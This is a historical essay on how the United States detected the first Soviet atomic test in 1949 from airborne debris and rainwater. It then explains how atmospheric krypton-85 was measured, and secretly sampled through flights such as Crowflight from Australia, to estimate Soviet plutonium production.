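The evidence for uranium came from neptunium-239, which forms from uranium-238 in a bomb as it does in a reactor. A large amount of neptunium in bomb debris means that a lot of ordinary uranium was close to the core when it exploded. American designers had surrounded the cores of their own bombs with a heavy uranium shell called a tamper, which reflects neutrons back into the core and holds it together slightly longer.

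Tracerlab had not yet calibrated its neptunium measurements when the samples arrived, so Los Alamos irradiated the necessary material over the weekend of 10 September and delivered it on the Monday. The work was urgent because neptunium-239 has a half-life of only 2.4 days. By that Monday less than 2 per cent of the original amount remained, and another week would have removed seven-eighths of the remainder.

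AFOAT-1 concluded that the Soviet device was a plutonium bomb with a uranium tamper. The Bush panel compared its composition to that of the bomb the United States had tested at Alamogordo, New Mexico, in July 1945, which had the same design as the Nagasaki bomb. However, Hewlett and Duncan write that the composition still could not be determined conclusively on 19 September, and the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), dated 25 October, describes the bomb as only "probably" plutonium.

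Invention & Technology argues correctly that the Soviet Union had spied on a massive scale, but its evidence, the bomb's resemblance to the Nagasaki bomb, is weak. Chemists could identify the bomb's materials from the debris, and perhaps infer something about their arrangement, but American designers had chosen the same materials for sound physical reasons and Soviet designers might have done so independently. Stronger evidence came a few months later, with the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

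### The rain at Kodiak

The Navy had been collecting its own evidence. Its gamma-ray detector at Kodiak gave strong signals during rain between 6 and 17 September, and operators there treated the rainwater and flew the resulting sludge to Washington. The air monitor at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington responded on 10 September, and chemists there collected rainwater when it next rained, on the 13th.

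Friedman and colleagues say that the Kodiak rain samples gave tens of thousands of counts per minute from the main fission products. The Air Force had sent the Navy a filter from one of its flights, but it gave only a few counts per minute, and the Navy's chemists did not think it worth interrupting their other work. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the rain samples, since the Air Force had 167 filter papers that measured above 1,000 counts per minute.

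The most important substance found in the rain was plutonium. From the Kodiak material, the Navy's chemists separated a fraction that emitted about ten alpha particles per minute. Plutonium emits this form of radiation, and the distance the particles travel depends on their energy. Maurice Shapiro, a physicist at the laboratory, measured their tracks in a thick photographic emulsion and found the lengths consistent with plutonium. Northrup and Rock add that Los Alamos purified the sample and that a chemist at the University of California then examined its isotopes. Their proportions pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident. This analysis came after Truman's announcement, so it confirmed the finding but did not contribute to the original decision.

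Friedman and colleagues emphasize the rainwater evidence, while Northrup and Rock mention it only briefly. The aircraft samples gave the first warning, at least three days before the rainwater did. The Navy's report is dated 22 September, three days after the panel met, although the panel had heard the Navy's results. Burr takes a middle position and considers the rainwater critically important to the scientific agreement that followed. If the Air Force's flights had missed the cloud, rain samples from Kodiak would probably have revealed it within days. The two methods had different weaknesses, so their agreement was stronger evidence than another hundred filter papers would have been.

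Some groups could date the explosion much more precisely than others. The figures below come from Invention & Technology, Burr, Friedman and colleagues, and Northrup and Rock.

| Group | Evidence | Date of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Tracerlab | Isotopes on aircraft filters | 29 August, 00:00 Greenwich time |
| AFOAT-1 | Filters and other analyses | 27 to 30 August |
| US Weather Bureau | Movement of air masses | 27 to 29 August |
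| Naval Research Laboratory | Isotopes in rainwater | Probably not before 24 August |
| Los Alamos | Isotopes in samples from AFOAT-1 | Probably within the past month (report of 4 October) |
| Later analysis of sound recordings | Weak signals at two stations | 29 August, about 01:00 Greenwich time |

### Persuading the government

William Webster, who advised the Secretary of Defense on atomic energy, had foreseen on 8 September that the evidence might not persuade everyone, because it was indirect, depended on sophisticated interpretation, and contradicted what most experts had predicted. He suggested that a committee of eminent scientists examine it, and this committee became the Bush panel.

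The panel met on Monday 19 September at AFOAT-1's headquarters. Its other members were Oppenheimer, the physicist Robert Bacher, who had served on the AEC, and Admiral William Parsons. They questioned the scientists who had collected and analysed the samples, and heard from a British delegation under William Penney. By mid-afternoon they had agreed on a text drafted by Oppenheimer, who had once dismissed the programme. It described the findings as "consistent with" the explosion of an atomic bomb, but Northrup and Rock report that it also stated the panel's belief that a bomb had exploded.

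Most of the people who knew about the samples had been convinced since 14 September that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, but Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, was not. Webster told him that 95 per cent of the experts believed the test had happened, and Johnson agreed with the other 5 per cent. When Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, went to see Truman on 20 September, the President was also unsure that the Russians had the bomb.

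The announcement was delayed partly by doubt and partly by other events. Britain had just devalued the pound, the United States faced possible strikes, and the United Nations General Assembly was meeting in New York. The diplomat Carlton Savage (1949), who helped prepare answers to expected questions about the news, recorded that the American and British foreign ministers both advised against an announcement. Truman's press secretary, Charles Ross, told Savage that the public had already had about as much bad news as it could stand.

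On the other side, Bacher warned that three hundred people knew and somebody would talk. Oppenheimer thought the government was again trying to keep a secret that no longer existed, because the Russians obviously knew about their own bomb.

Truman announced the news on Friday 23 September. He had told Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the congressional atomic energy committee, on Thursday that he would do so, and Savage heard at nine on Friday morning that the announcement would come at eleven. According to Northrup and Rock, some officials at a meeting that morning wanted to wait a few more days for fuller chemical analysis, but a telephone call interrupted with word that a rumour of the test would be on the streets within an hour, so the announcement had to go out at once. Since Truman had already planned to make the announcement on Friday, the rumour can at most have affected the timing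 that day.

The statement referred to an atomic "explosion" and avoided the word "bomb", which Hewlett and Duncan suggest may have reflected Truman's remaining doubts. The statement gave no date and did not explain how the Americans knew. Members of McMahon's committee were alarmed, and some talked vaguely of military reprisals.

The announcement probably surprised the Soviet leadership as well. According to Burr, Stalin did not know that the United States had a system for detecting nuclear tests, and had hoped to keep the Soviet test secret to avoid encouraging the Americans to build more weapons. Soviet spies at the British embassy later found out how the system worked.

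The official Soviet reply tried to suggest that the country had had the bomb since 1947. The Navy had some evidence against an earlier test. In July 1948, one of its chemists sampled pond water in the Aleutians and at Kodiak and found no fission products. Friedman and colleagues conclude from this that no Soviet bomb had exploded in the air for several years. The samples could not rule out that the Soviet Union had a bomb it had not tested.

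### Detection without warning

Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, finds that a report of 24 August, five days before the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The CIA's estimating office repeated that date in a paper of 20 September, a day after the Bush panel had accepted the evidence of a Soviet explosion. By then the CIA's director had known for at least eleven days that something might have happened. Burr's explanation is that the office had very little to do with scientific intelligence.

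The forecasts had got worse with further work. In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor had estimated that the first Soviet bomb would come between 1950 and 1953, and over the next two years its analysts moved their best guess to the later end of that range. They relied heavily on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore. In June 1947 they calculated that the calcium leaving Bitterfeld was enough for two large plutonium reactors. They dismissed the result because the known ore reserves could not have supported such a programme. But the Russians were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about.

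Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained on 29 September of an "almost total failure" to estimate Soviet progress. But Hillenkoetter told Congress in October that the estimate had been only a few months out. That was true of mid-1950, which the CIA had called remotely possible, but the date it had called most probable, mid-1953, was wrong by nearly four years.

The sampling network succeeded where these forecasts had failed, but it could detect a test only after the fact, because aircraft cannot collect debris until a bomb has exploded. The first filter alert came five days after the test, the laboratory needed almost four more days to identify fission products, and the President announced the explosion on the twenty-fifth day. If the Soviet Union had used its first bomb in a surprise attack instead of a test, the filters would have been no help. The government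 could not have used them in July 1949 to learn that a test was coming or where Soviet engineers were preparing it.

### What the samples left unknown

The samples did not give the exact place, time or size of the explosion, and September searches of the sound and seismic records found nothing. Two weak signals later turned up in the Army's sound recordings. According to Burr, they allowed American analysts to locate the test to within 100 miles and time it to within ten minutes. Northrup and Rock give the resulting yield as about 20 kilotons, equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT.

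Invention & Technology says that the amount of debris, combined with knowledge of the weather, gave a decent estimate of the bomb's yield. Northrup and Rock, who were closer to the work, write that nobody could determine the yield closely without sound or seismic records. Their account is more plausible, because a yield estimate would have required the total amount of debris in a cloud spread over half the hemisphere, and the filters gave only rough amounts.

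These details spread slowly through the government. On 25 October the CIA still placed the test "somewhere in Siberia" at around the beginning of September, a vaguer estimate than AFOAT-1 had reported five weeks earlier.

The dust also could not show how many more bombs the Soviet Union had or could make. CIA analysts reasoned that at least one reactor must have been running since about October 1948 to produce the plutonium for the bomb they knew about. They thought a second might be in operation and possibly a third on the way, but they had only indirect indications of either. The Air Force said in a report of 5 October that the Soviet Union could deliver atomic weapons by bomber to the north-western United States. Burr writes that this had little to do with the real situation, in which the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not start producing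 them in quantity until 1953.

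## Why does krypton-85 in the air measure plutonium production?

The number of bombs the Soviet Union could build after its first test depended on how much plutonium it was separating. On 21 March 1951 two AFOAT-1 scientists, R. C. Maude and Doyle Northrup, sent Robert LeBaron, the Secretary of Defense's deputy for atomic energy, a top-secret memorandum explaining how to measure this from the air. Burr includes the memorandum in his collection of declassified documents.

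### The argument of March 1951

Dorling quotes the main steps of the argument, which in plainer words are:

1. In a reactor running on natural uranium, the weight of krypton-85 produced is directly proportional to the weight of plutonium produced.
2. Dissolving the fuel to recover the plutonium releases the krypton into the air, in proportion to the plutonium recovered.
3. The total weight of krypton-85 in the atmosphere is therefore a measure of all the plutonium that anyone has separated.
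4. The atmosphere contained no krypton-85 before 1944.

AFOAT-1 would find the Soviet share by subtracting the krypton released by the United States and its allies from the total. Maude and Northrup reported that AFOAT-1 and the AEC already had a method of measuring the total, and they expected it to be accurate to about 5 per cent within six to eight months. Dorling writes that the monitoring programme took considerably longer to develop than planned.

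The fourth step is very nearly true. Cosmic rays turn a little of the air's stable krypton into krypton-85, and natural uranium adds even less. *Krypton-85 in the atmosphere* (Korsakov and Tertyshnik, 2013) puts the worldwide amount from cosmic rays at 0.37 TBq. A reprocessing plant releases that much krypton-85 when it separates about 22 grams of plutonium, so the natural background was effectively zero.

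Because of the second step, krypton-85 in the air does not measure plutonium still inside unopened fuel. This hardly matters for estimating the number of bombs, because nobody can use the plutonium in a bomb until it is out of the fuel.

The third step needs two corrections. Krypton-85 decays by about 6 per cent a year, so about a third of any that Hanford released at the start of 1945 had decayed by March 1951. Repeated measurements can correct for this, because the amount released in a year equals the rise in the atmospheric total plus the amount that decayed during the year. If the world released krypton-85 at a constant rate, the total would eventually level off at about fifteen and a half years' worth of releases.

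The other correction is for krypton from bomb tests, which was trivial in 1951 but became more significant when countries started testing much larger weapons. Korsakov and Tertyshnik cite an estimate that 7,840 TBq of krypton from tests was still in the air in 2010. If most of it dated from around 1962, the tests released roughly 170,000 TBq, about as much as separating ten tonnes of plutonium would release.

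### How much krypton comes with a kilogram of plutonium

The first step matters most, because any error in the ratio of krypton to plutonium carries over directly into the plutonium estimate. Two figures are enough to estimate the ratio. According to Korsakov and Tertyshnik, 1,000 fissions produce an average of three krypton-85 atoms. A reactor makes about 0.9 kilograms of plutonium for each kilogram of uranium-235 it fissions.

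One kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.56 × 10²⁴ atoms. If all of them split, they produce:

2.56 × 10²⁴ × 0.003 = 7.7 × 10²¹ atoms of krypton-85

These atoms weigh about 1.1 grams. With a half-life of 10.76 years, or 3.4 × 10⁸ seconds, a fraction of 2.04 × 10⁻⁹ decays each second. The activity is therefore:

7.7 × 10²¹ × 2.04 × 10⁻⁹ = 1.57 × 10¹³ Bq, or 15.7 TBq

The same fissions led to 0.9 kilograms of plutonium, so the ratio is 15.7/0.9, or about 17 TBq of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium.

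Schoeppner gives the same figure, about 17 TBq per kilogram, for fuel irradiated only briefly in a heavy-water reactor, a type that runs on natural uranium and is well suited to producing weapon-grade plutonium. The calculation is less precise than this close agreement suggests, because both of its starting figures are rounded.

Other published values are a little lower. Schoeppner's *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East* uses 16 TBq per kilogram, before any decay, as a minimum for weapon-grade plutonium. But the IAEA's figure for Magnox fuel, 110 TBq for eight kilograms of plutonium after a year's cooling, implies just under 15 TBq per kilogram when the fuel left the reactor, so 16 is not really a minimum. An analyst who assumed 17 when the true ratio was 15 would underestimate the plutonium by about 12 per cent, however accurately the laboratory had measured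 the krypton.

### Burnup and storage

The ratio also depends on how long the fuel stays in the reactor. Engineers measure this by burnup, the heat energy that each kilogram of fuel has produced. The IAEA's Magnox example has a very low burnup, 0.55 megawatt-days per kilogram.

As burnup increases, krypton keeps accumulating with every fission, but plutonium builds up more and more slowly because some of it splits in the reactor and some absorbs neutrons and eventually turns into other elements. Fuel with a higher burnup therefore contains more krypton per kilogram of plutonium.

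The amount of krypton-85 released per kilogram of plutonium also depends on the type of reactor. Most modern power stations use light-water reactors, whose fuel has extra uranium-235, so more of the neutrons split uranium-235 and fewer turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Schoeppner gives at least 32 TBq of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium for this fuel, even at low burnup, which is nearly twice the figure for the heavy-water reactor.

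Maude and Northrup's claim of direct proportion is therefore an approximation, but a good one for the programme they wanted to measure. They limited the claim to natural-uranium reactors, and bomb-makers keep burnup low to avoid the heavier plutonium isotopes.

Krypton also decays while fuel waits for reprocessing, and the plutonium-239 hardly decays at all. Applying the half-life to Schoeppner's two starting figures gives these ratios, in TBq of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium:

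| Fuel, at low burnup | On leaving the reactor | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water reactor | 17 | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Light-water reactor | 32 | 30 | 23 | 17 |

Power-station fuel stored for ten years can therefore release as much krypton per kilogram of plutonium as recently discharged fuel from a weapons reactor, and an analyst could not distinguish the two from krypton alone. Storage caused less error in estimates for the early Soviet programme, because low-burnup fuel needs less cooling and a country trying to build bombs quickly would not leave it in a pond for ten years.

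### Why krypton and not something else

A good tracer of reprocessing must last until workers dissolve the fuel, must escape from the plant, and must then stay in the air. The table below uses the IAEA's figures, as Schoeppner reproduces them, for the shares of krypton, tritium and caesium released.

| Isotope | Half-life | Share released to the air | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krypton-85 | 10.8 years | 100% | Its own decay |
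| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | Almost none left to release after a year | Decay during cooling |
| Iodine-131 | 8 days | Almost none left to release after a year | Decay during cooling, filters, rain |
| Tritium | 12 years | 30% | Liquid waste, rain |
| Caesium-137 | About 30 years | 0.0000003% | Filters, rain, settling |

Iodine-131, which lasts slightly longer than xenon-133, was of interest early on. In 1949 the Hanford plant deliberately released large quantities of radioactive material, particularly iodine-131, in a trial, Operation Green Run. Another trial, Operation Bluenose, tested krypton-85.

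An operator can defeat iodine monitoring by waiting, since only about 0.04 per cent of the iodine-131 is left after three months. Filters also catch most iodine. The IAEA estimates that 8 per cent of iodine-129, which behaves the same way chemically, escapes. Rain then washes iodine out of the air. Some of it gets into vegetation and can build up to detectable levels in the thyroids of livestock, but Schoeppner does not consider this a timely or reliable way to find a reprocessing plant.

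Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, has nearly the same half-life as krypton-85 but is less useful for detecting plutonium production. The IAEA's Magnox fuel contains about 25 times less tritium than krypton-85, measured by activity. About 70 per cent of the tritium leaves the plant in liquid waste, mostly as water, so the plant releases 85 times more krypton-85 than tritium to the air. Schoeppner reports that gaseous tritium is detectable only within about 10 kilometres, even for plants that separate more than 120 kilograms of plutonium a year. Reactors also release tritium, which makes it a less specific sign of reprocessing.

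The little caesium-137 that gets past a plant's filters falls to the ground or washes out in rain, so it may help an inspector near the plant but cannot give a worldwide total.

Another advantage of krypton, according to Dorling, is that living things do not absorb it into their tissues as they do iodine. Plant operators therefore had little safety reason to catch it, and doing so would have been difficult and expensive. The Americans could expect Soviet plants to go on releasing krypton unless somebody told the operators that it could be used to measure plutonium production.

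### Getting krypton out of the air

A cubic metre of air contains 1.14 cubic centimetres of krypton, nearly all of it stable. Korsakov and Tertyshnik point out that this proportion is the same at every place and height. A laboratory can therefore measure the activity per cubic centimetre of krypton and multiply by 1.14 to get the activity of a cubic metre of air. It does not need to recover all the krypton or know exactly how much air it started with.

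Kersting, Schlosser and colleagues (2020), in *Krypton-85 datasets of the northern and southern hemisphere*, describe the method German scientists use:

1. A pump draws air through a column of activated charcoal at about one litre a minute for a week, or about 10 cubic metres in all. Liquid nitrogen cools the charcoal, which traps most of the krypton. Low pressure keeps the air's oxygen and nitrogen from condensing.
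2. An operator heats the column to 300°C to drive off the trapped gas, and helium carries the gas into a one-litre aluminium container for shipment to the laboratory in Freiburg.
3. Chemists freeze out the carbon dioxide and pass the rest through a smaller cold charcoal trap, which holds the krypton while most of the remaining oxygen, nitrogen and argon flows away.
4. A gas chromatograph, in which different gases travel through a packed tube at different speeds, separates the krypton from xenon.
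5. The krypton, now 2 to 5 millilitres of nearly pure gas, goes into a counter.

Since 10 cubic metres of air contain about 11 millilitres of krypton, the process loses more than half of it.

The counter is a metal tube filled with gas, with a wire at high voltage along its centre. Krypton-85 decays by emitting a beta particle (a fast electron), which knocks other electrons out of the gas. These accelerate towards the wire and knock out more, producing an electrical pulse for each decay. The krypton has to be inside the tube because beta particles do not travel far through solid material, and only about 0.4 per cent of decays also emit a gamma ray, which could reach a detector outside.

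Kersting and colleagues report a measurement uncertainty of about 3 per cent and a detection limit of around 0.004 Bq per cubic metre of air. *Improved and automated krypton assay for low-background xenon detectors with Auto-RGMS* (2025) gives today's level in Europe as 1.39 Bq per cubic metre. At that level, three millilitres of krypton undergo nearly four decays a second, or 1,000 in less than five minutes, which is enough to reduce the random error to about 3 per cent. If the air held a hundredth as much krypton-85, the same precision would take almost eight hours, even with a perfect counter that recorded no background radiation.

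With enough counting time, the remaining error probably comes mostly from calibration. Korsakov and Tertyshnik found that their Russian measurements averaged about 15 per cent below those from Heidelberg and Freiburg. They suggest that either the German cities were closer to western Europe's reprocessing plants or the two groups had calibrated their instruments differently. If calibration was the cause, one of the groups had an error five times the usual 3 per cent.

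The Russian group also collected krypton differently, taking monthly samples from 1971 at factories that made oxygen by liquefying air, with krypton as a by-product. Each sample bottle held 0.7 litres at 30 to 50 atmospheres, so it contained the krypton from at least 18,000 cubic metres of air. The scientists waited a month for any radon to decay and then counted the beta particles with a scintillation cell, a detector that flashes when a particle hits it. They distrusted counters with krypton inside because the gas mixture needed careful control and false pulses could inflate the result.

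This was a cheap way to get large samples from a great deal of air, and the krypton was radioactive enough to measure without specially shielded counters. But the scientists could sample only where there was a suitable factory, so the method was poor for studying how krypton varied with latitude. Other groups studied that variation with equipment mounted on ships.

### Counting atoms instead of decays

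Counting decays misses most of the krypton-85 in a sample. Collon, Kutschera and Lu note in *Tracing Noble Gas Radionuclides in the Environment* that only about one atom in a thousand decays in a week. A litre of European air contains around 700,000 krypton-85 atoms, but only one decays every twelve minutes. An instrument that could detect the atoms themselves would need far less air.

Atom trap trace analysis uses lasers to detect individual krypton-85 atoms. Atoms absorb light only at particular frequencies, which differ slightly between isotopes, so a laser can act on krypton-85 alone. *Enhancement of the 81Kr and 85Kr count rates by optical pumping* (2020) explains that no suitable laser exists for krypton in its normal state. The instrument therefore first passes the gas through an electrical discharge, which puts about one atom in a thousand into a longer-lasting excited state. Laser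 beams slow these atoms, then laser light and magnetic fields hold any krypton-85 atom in a small trap, while other isotopes pass through or bounce away. The trapped atom stays there for about half a second, glowing brightly enough for a detector to register it.

The technique has improved quickly. The early system that Collon and colleagues describe needed 50 microlitres of krypton (a microlitre is a thousandth of a millilitre) and counted 240 krypton-85 atoms an hour from modern air. *Setting a Limit on Anthropogenic Sources of Atmospheric 81Kr* (2017) reports a rate of 8,740 an hour.

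The main practical difficulty was contamination. Krypton atoms stick in the walls of the instrument and come out during the next measurement, so operators used to flush it with xenon for 36 hours between samples. Zappala, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid processing of 85Kr/Kr ratios using Atom Trap Trace Analysis*, cut the time per sample from 48 hours to four. They also tested krypton collected before the nuclear age, which should have contained practically no krypton-85, and still counted 150 atoms an hour. Each measurement needed 5 to 10 microlitres of krypton, the amount in about 4 to 9 litres of air, and had an uncertainty of 3 to 5 per cent.

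Atom traps are therefore no more precise for krypton-85 than the older German counters, but they need about a thousandth of the air. Their precision may also improve. *High-precision 81Kr dating overcomes radiocarbon limits in Late Pleistocene groundwater* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports reducing the uncertainty for krypton-81, a much rarer natural isotope, from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. *Tracer Applications of Noble Gas Radionuclides in the Geosciences* (2013) describes a trap that a group at Hamburg University began building specifically to monitor reprocessing. The group wanted to analyse a single litre of air, which anyone could collect by opening the valve on an evacuated bottle.

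### From one sample to the whole atmosphere

An accurate measurement of one sample gives the amount of krypton-85 in that air. Maude and Northrup needed the amount in the entire atmosphere, so they also had to know how evenly the gas had spread.

Winds spread a release around the middle latitudes within weeks, but Schoeppner writes that north-south movement is about ten times slower. Air takes one to two months to mix between the middle latitudes and the tropics, and about a year to mix between the hemispheres. Krypton-85 lasts long enough to spread everywhere, but nearly all of it is released in the northern hemisphere, so the concentration in the southern hemisphere always lags behind.

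Kersting, Brander and Suckow (2021), in *Modelling 85Kr datasets with python for applications in tracer hydrology*, represent this with two boxes of well-mixed air, one for each hemisphere. If N and S are the concentrations in the north and south, Q is the rate at which northern plants add krypton, λ is the decay constant and τ is the exchange time between hemispheres, then:

dN/dt = Q - λN - (N - S)/τ

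dS/dt = -λS + (N - S)/τ

The last term in each equation is the krypton that crosses the equator. The north loses exactly what the south gains, so these terms cancel when the equations are added:

Q = dN/dt + dS/dt + λ(N + S)

An analyst with good measurements from both hemispheres can calculate the krypton-85 releases without knowing how fast air crosses the equator. If only northern measurements are available, the analyst has to assume an exchange time and use it to estimate the southern level. Kersting, Brander and Suckow use 1.25 years in their example.

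Ignoring the southern hemisphere would have caused a large error in the early years. If plants start releasing krypton at a constant rate into clean air, the exchange time is 1.25 years and decay is negligible, the northern hemisphere holds about 65 per cent of the krypton after two years. Assuming that the south held the same amount would overestimate the total by 30 per cent. After ten years the error would be about 6 per cent, because the difference between the hemispheres stays the same while the total grows. The error would shrink more slowly if releases kept increasing, as they would while countries built more reactors.

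Measurements show the same pattern. Collon and colleagues write that northern levels can be about 20 per cent higher than southern ones, but by 2010, after decades of accumulation, Schoeppner's figures are 1.36 Bq per cubic metre in the north and 1.30 in the south. Levels also vary within a hemisphere. Korsakov and Tertyshnik found about 8 per cent less krypton-85 at Yerevan (40 degrees north) than at Novomoskovsk (54 degrees north).

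AFOAT-1 did not have measurements like these in 1951. Burr reports that a Pentagon review that July gave the method high priority, but listed among its difficulties poor knowledge of how krypton-85 was distributed in the atmosphere. The expected 5 per cent accuracy was therefore more plausible for measuring the krypton in a bottle than for estimating the total in the atmosphere.

The krypton-85 released by plutonium separation also became diluted as it spread through the atmosphere. Korsakov and Tertyshnik calculate that 1 Bq per cubic metre in the northern middle latitudes corresponds to about 3.2 million TBq worldwide. At 17 TBq of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium, separating a tonne of plutonium would raise the level at those latitudes by only about 0.005 Bq per cubic metre, barely above the detection limit of the modern German method. A tonne is 125 times the amount the IAEA considers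 enough for a first bomb. Detecting smaller changes in the worldwide total would take larger air samples or many repeated measurements.

Samples taken near a reprocessing plant have the opposite problem, because a fresh plume can contain far more krypton than the surrounding air. The German and Swiss stations have recorded up to 6 Bq per cubic metre, while no southern station in the same collection has exceeded 1.5. To remove these peaks, Kersting, Brander and Suckow fit a curve through only the lowest northern reading in each 90-day period. Sampling at higher altitudes also helps. Schoeppner writes that emissions can take about a week to rise above 6 kilometres, where British aircraft collected air, and have mixed well by then, so a sample from there is less likely to contain mostly one plant's latest release.

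## How were krypton samples collected, and why was the method kept secret?

American scientists first tried to track plutonium production from the air at one of their own plants. On the night of 2 December 1949, three months after the first Soviet test, workers at Hanford dissolved fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, instead of the usual three months or so. Engineers called such fuel "green", so the trial became known as the Green Run. The Air Force wanted to find out how well its instruments could follow the plume from a plutonium plant, and the Soviets might use fuel just as fresh if they were in a hurry.

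The short cooling time made the release highly radioactive. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so a quarter of it remained after 16 days, about 600 times as much as after three months. A committee that President Clinton appointed in 1994 to investigate government radiation experiments estimated that the release contained about 8,000 curies (300 TBq) of iodine-131, around twice what the planners had intended. Vegetation in the area briefly carried up to 400 times the radioactivity then considered safe for livestock over the long term.

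People downwind breathed in some of the iodine and could swallow more in milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass. Iodine collects in the thyroid gland, and children are most at risk. Nobody warned the residents, and the release did not become public until 1986. The dose from milk was probably reduced by the time of year, since few cows graze in December. Hanford's ordinary operations had also released about a hundred times as much iodine between 1944 and 1947, so the Green Run accounted for only a small part of long-standing residents' exposure. That does little to excuse a deliberate release, but it makes it very hard to link any particular illness to that night.

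An aircraft might follow a plume of iodine towards a plant, but iodine-131 decays too quickly to give a running total of the plutonium separated. Operation Bluenose, the Hanford trial that tested krypton-85, was closer to the later monitoring programme, though much less about it is public. The trial would not have needed green (briefly cooled) fuel, because krypton-85 hardly decays during three months of cooling.

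### The British flights

The Americans could not estimate Soviet plutonium production from krypton-85 without knowing how much of the gas their allies released. Maude and Northrup's memorandum of March 1951 was mainly about technical cooperation with Britain and Canada. As Dorling quotes it, they believed that Britain had not yet released any krypton-85 but would be processing plutonium "in considerable quantities" by that autumn. Unless the Americans knew how much, they would count British plutonium as Soviet. They already knew the releases from Chalk River in Canada reasonably well. Burr notes that the French programme later raised the same difficulty.

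Britain also helped develop the sampling itself, according to Dorling, who relies here on Goodman's *Spying on the Nuclear Bear* (2007), a history of British and American intelligence on the Soviet bomb. Britain flew its own krypton missions, codenamed Nomination and later Music. These were separate from the flights made north of Scotland in September 1949 to search for bomb dust. Published summaries disagree about the krypton flights' bases, routes and dates, so little beyond their names and purpose is certain.

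Dorling writes that the joint British and American monitoring programme was first called "Green Run", which was also the name of the Hanford trial. Either officials used the name twice or someone has confused the trial with the programme.

### Krypton sampling inside a public programme

American high-altitude krypton sampling began in 1957–58 as a secret addition to the High Altitude Sampling Program (HASP), which the Pentagon publicly announced on 3 September 1957 as a study of radioactive particles in the upper atmosphere. The programme used U-2s, built to photograph the Soviet Union, and two American versions of the British Canberra bomber, the JB-57 and the RB-57. The RB-57 could reach 65,000 feet, and the U-2 could go higher. The aircraft flew from Texas, New Mexico, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone. They flew straight north or south and back along the same line, which gave the operation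 its classified name, Crowflight.

Dorling describes ducts in the U-2's nose that led air through a series of filters. These would have caught fallout, but krypton passes through filters, so the aircraft must also have brought back samples of air, presumably compressed into bottles. The filters were useful cover because anyone who saw them would have recognised them as equipment for studying fallout.

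The fallout research was also real. Lehman (2016), in *Nuclear fallout and US weapons policy 1940-1964*, describes GABRIEL, a secret AEC study begun in 1949 to estimate how large a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union could be before its fallout threatened health worldwide. The first calculations gave a limit of about 60 megatons. Lehman writes that by 1958 Crowflight's samples had confirmed that this assessment was basically right. The cover story was therefore accurate but incomplete, and the public did not know that the same flights were also used to measure Soviet plutonium production.

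### Why the Southern Hemisphere mattered

According to a 1965 State Department document quoted by Dorling, the Air Force took samples "at various latitudes" to work out the total amount of krypton in the atmosphere. Without samples from the Southern Hemisphere, it would have had to estimate that hemisphere's share from an assumed rate of mixing.

Any error in the guess about the southern amount would have gone entirely into the Soviet figure, because the allied releases were already fixed. If the atmosphere held 100 units of krypton, 60 in the north and 40 in the south, and allied plants accounted for 70 of them, the Soviet share would be 30. Overestimating the southern amount by 10 per cent would raise the estimated total to 104 and the Soviet share to 34, which is 13 per cent too high.

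Good samples were also easier to collect in the Southern Hemisphere, which had no large plutonium plants to produce fresh plumes. Winds had already spread the krypton around each band of latitude, so it mattered little whether an aircraft took off from Argentina or Australia. Altitude mattered more, because stratospheric air mixes only slowly with the air below, and ground-level samples could not show how much krypton the stratosphere held.

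### Crowflight in Australia, 1960 to 1966

The first southern flights left from Buenos Aires under an April 1958 agreement. American officials were uneasy about the security and politics of working there, and on 4 July 1960 the US embassy in Canberra asked to fly from somewhere near Melbourne. Robert Menzies, the Australian Prime Minister, agreed the next day.

Dorling's account, based on declassified Australian files, gives this sequence:

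| Period | Base in Victoria | Sampling aircraft | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1960 | East Sale | Three U-2s, four JB-57s | One month, at 40–45° south |
| April–May 1961 | East Sale | Three U-2s, four JB-57s | Second sampling period, at 40–45° south |
| Late 1961 and March 1962 | East Sale | U-2s and JB-57s | As before, with extra flights to 60° south |
| September 1962 to early 1965 | Laverton and Avalon | Two U-2s, four JB-57s | Year-round, with one U-2 flight a month north to about Cooktown, in Queensland |
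| March 1965 to February 1966 | East Sale, with JB-57s at Avalon until about August 1965 | Two RB-57Fs, plus the JB-57s | RB-57Fs every Tuesday, between 60° and 17° south |

The Air Force had planned short campaigns for November 1961 and May 1962, but moved the second forward to March. The embassy suggested telling the press that the change was due to "technical considerations" or, if pressed, to recent Soviet tests. Dorling thinks the real reason was that the United States wanted a clean baseline before it resumed its own tests in the Pacific in late April.

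The flights to 60 degrees south went about 2,400 kilometres beyond East Sale, the farthest a JB-57 could go and return without refuelling in the air. Captain Lackey, an RB-57F pilot, told the Melbourne *Age* that anyone who ejected there would be alone except for the penguins.

On 17 September 1962, five days after the permanent detachment arrived, a JB-57 crashed just after take-off from Laverton, killing its crew of two. A month later another JB-57 crashed into the sea near Lorne, on the Victorian coast, killing two more people, but the sampling continued.

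Operations in Australia cost an average of $2.4 million a year (about $18 million in 2016 money), and the Air Force spent another $125,000 on the airfields. For five years this was the largest American defence or intelligence project in the country, yet the Australian cabinet never discussed it and the two governments never signed a formal agreement.

Lackey also told the *Age* more than officials liked. He said the Australian flights were part of a weekly survey from 80 degrees north to 60 degrees south. Aircraft from Fairbanks covered the northernmost stretch, followed by aircraft from Albuquerque and then Panama, whose range ended at 17 degrees south, where East Sale's began. He thought it would be useful if all the flights could follow the same longitude, so that no fallout could cross the line undetected. Even on different longitudes, the flights sampled nearly every latitude, which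 was what an analyst needed to estimate the total krypton in the atmosphere. Anyone who knew about the method could have worked that out from the newspaper.

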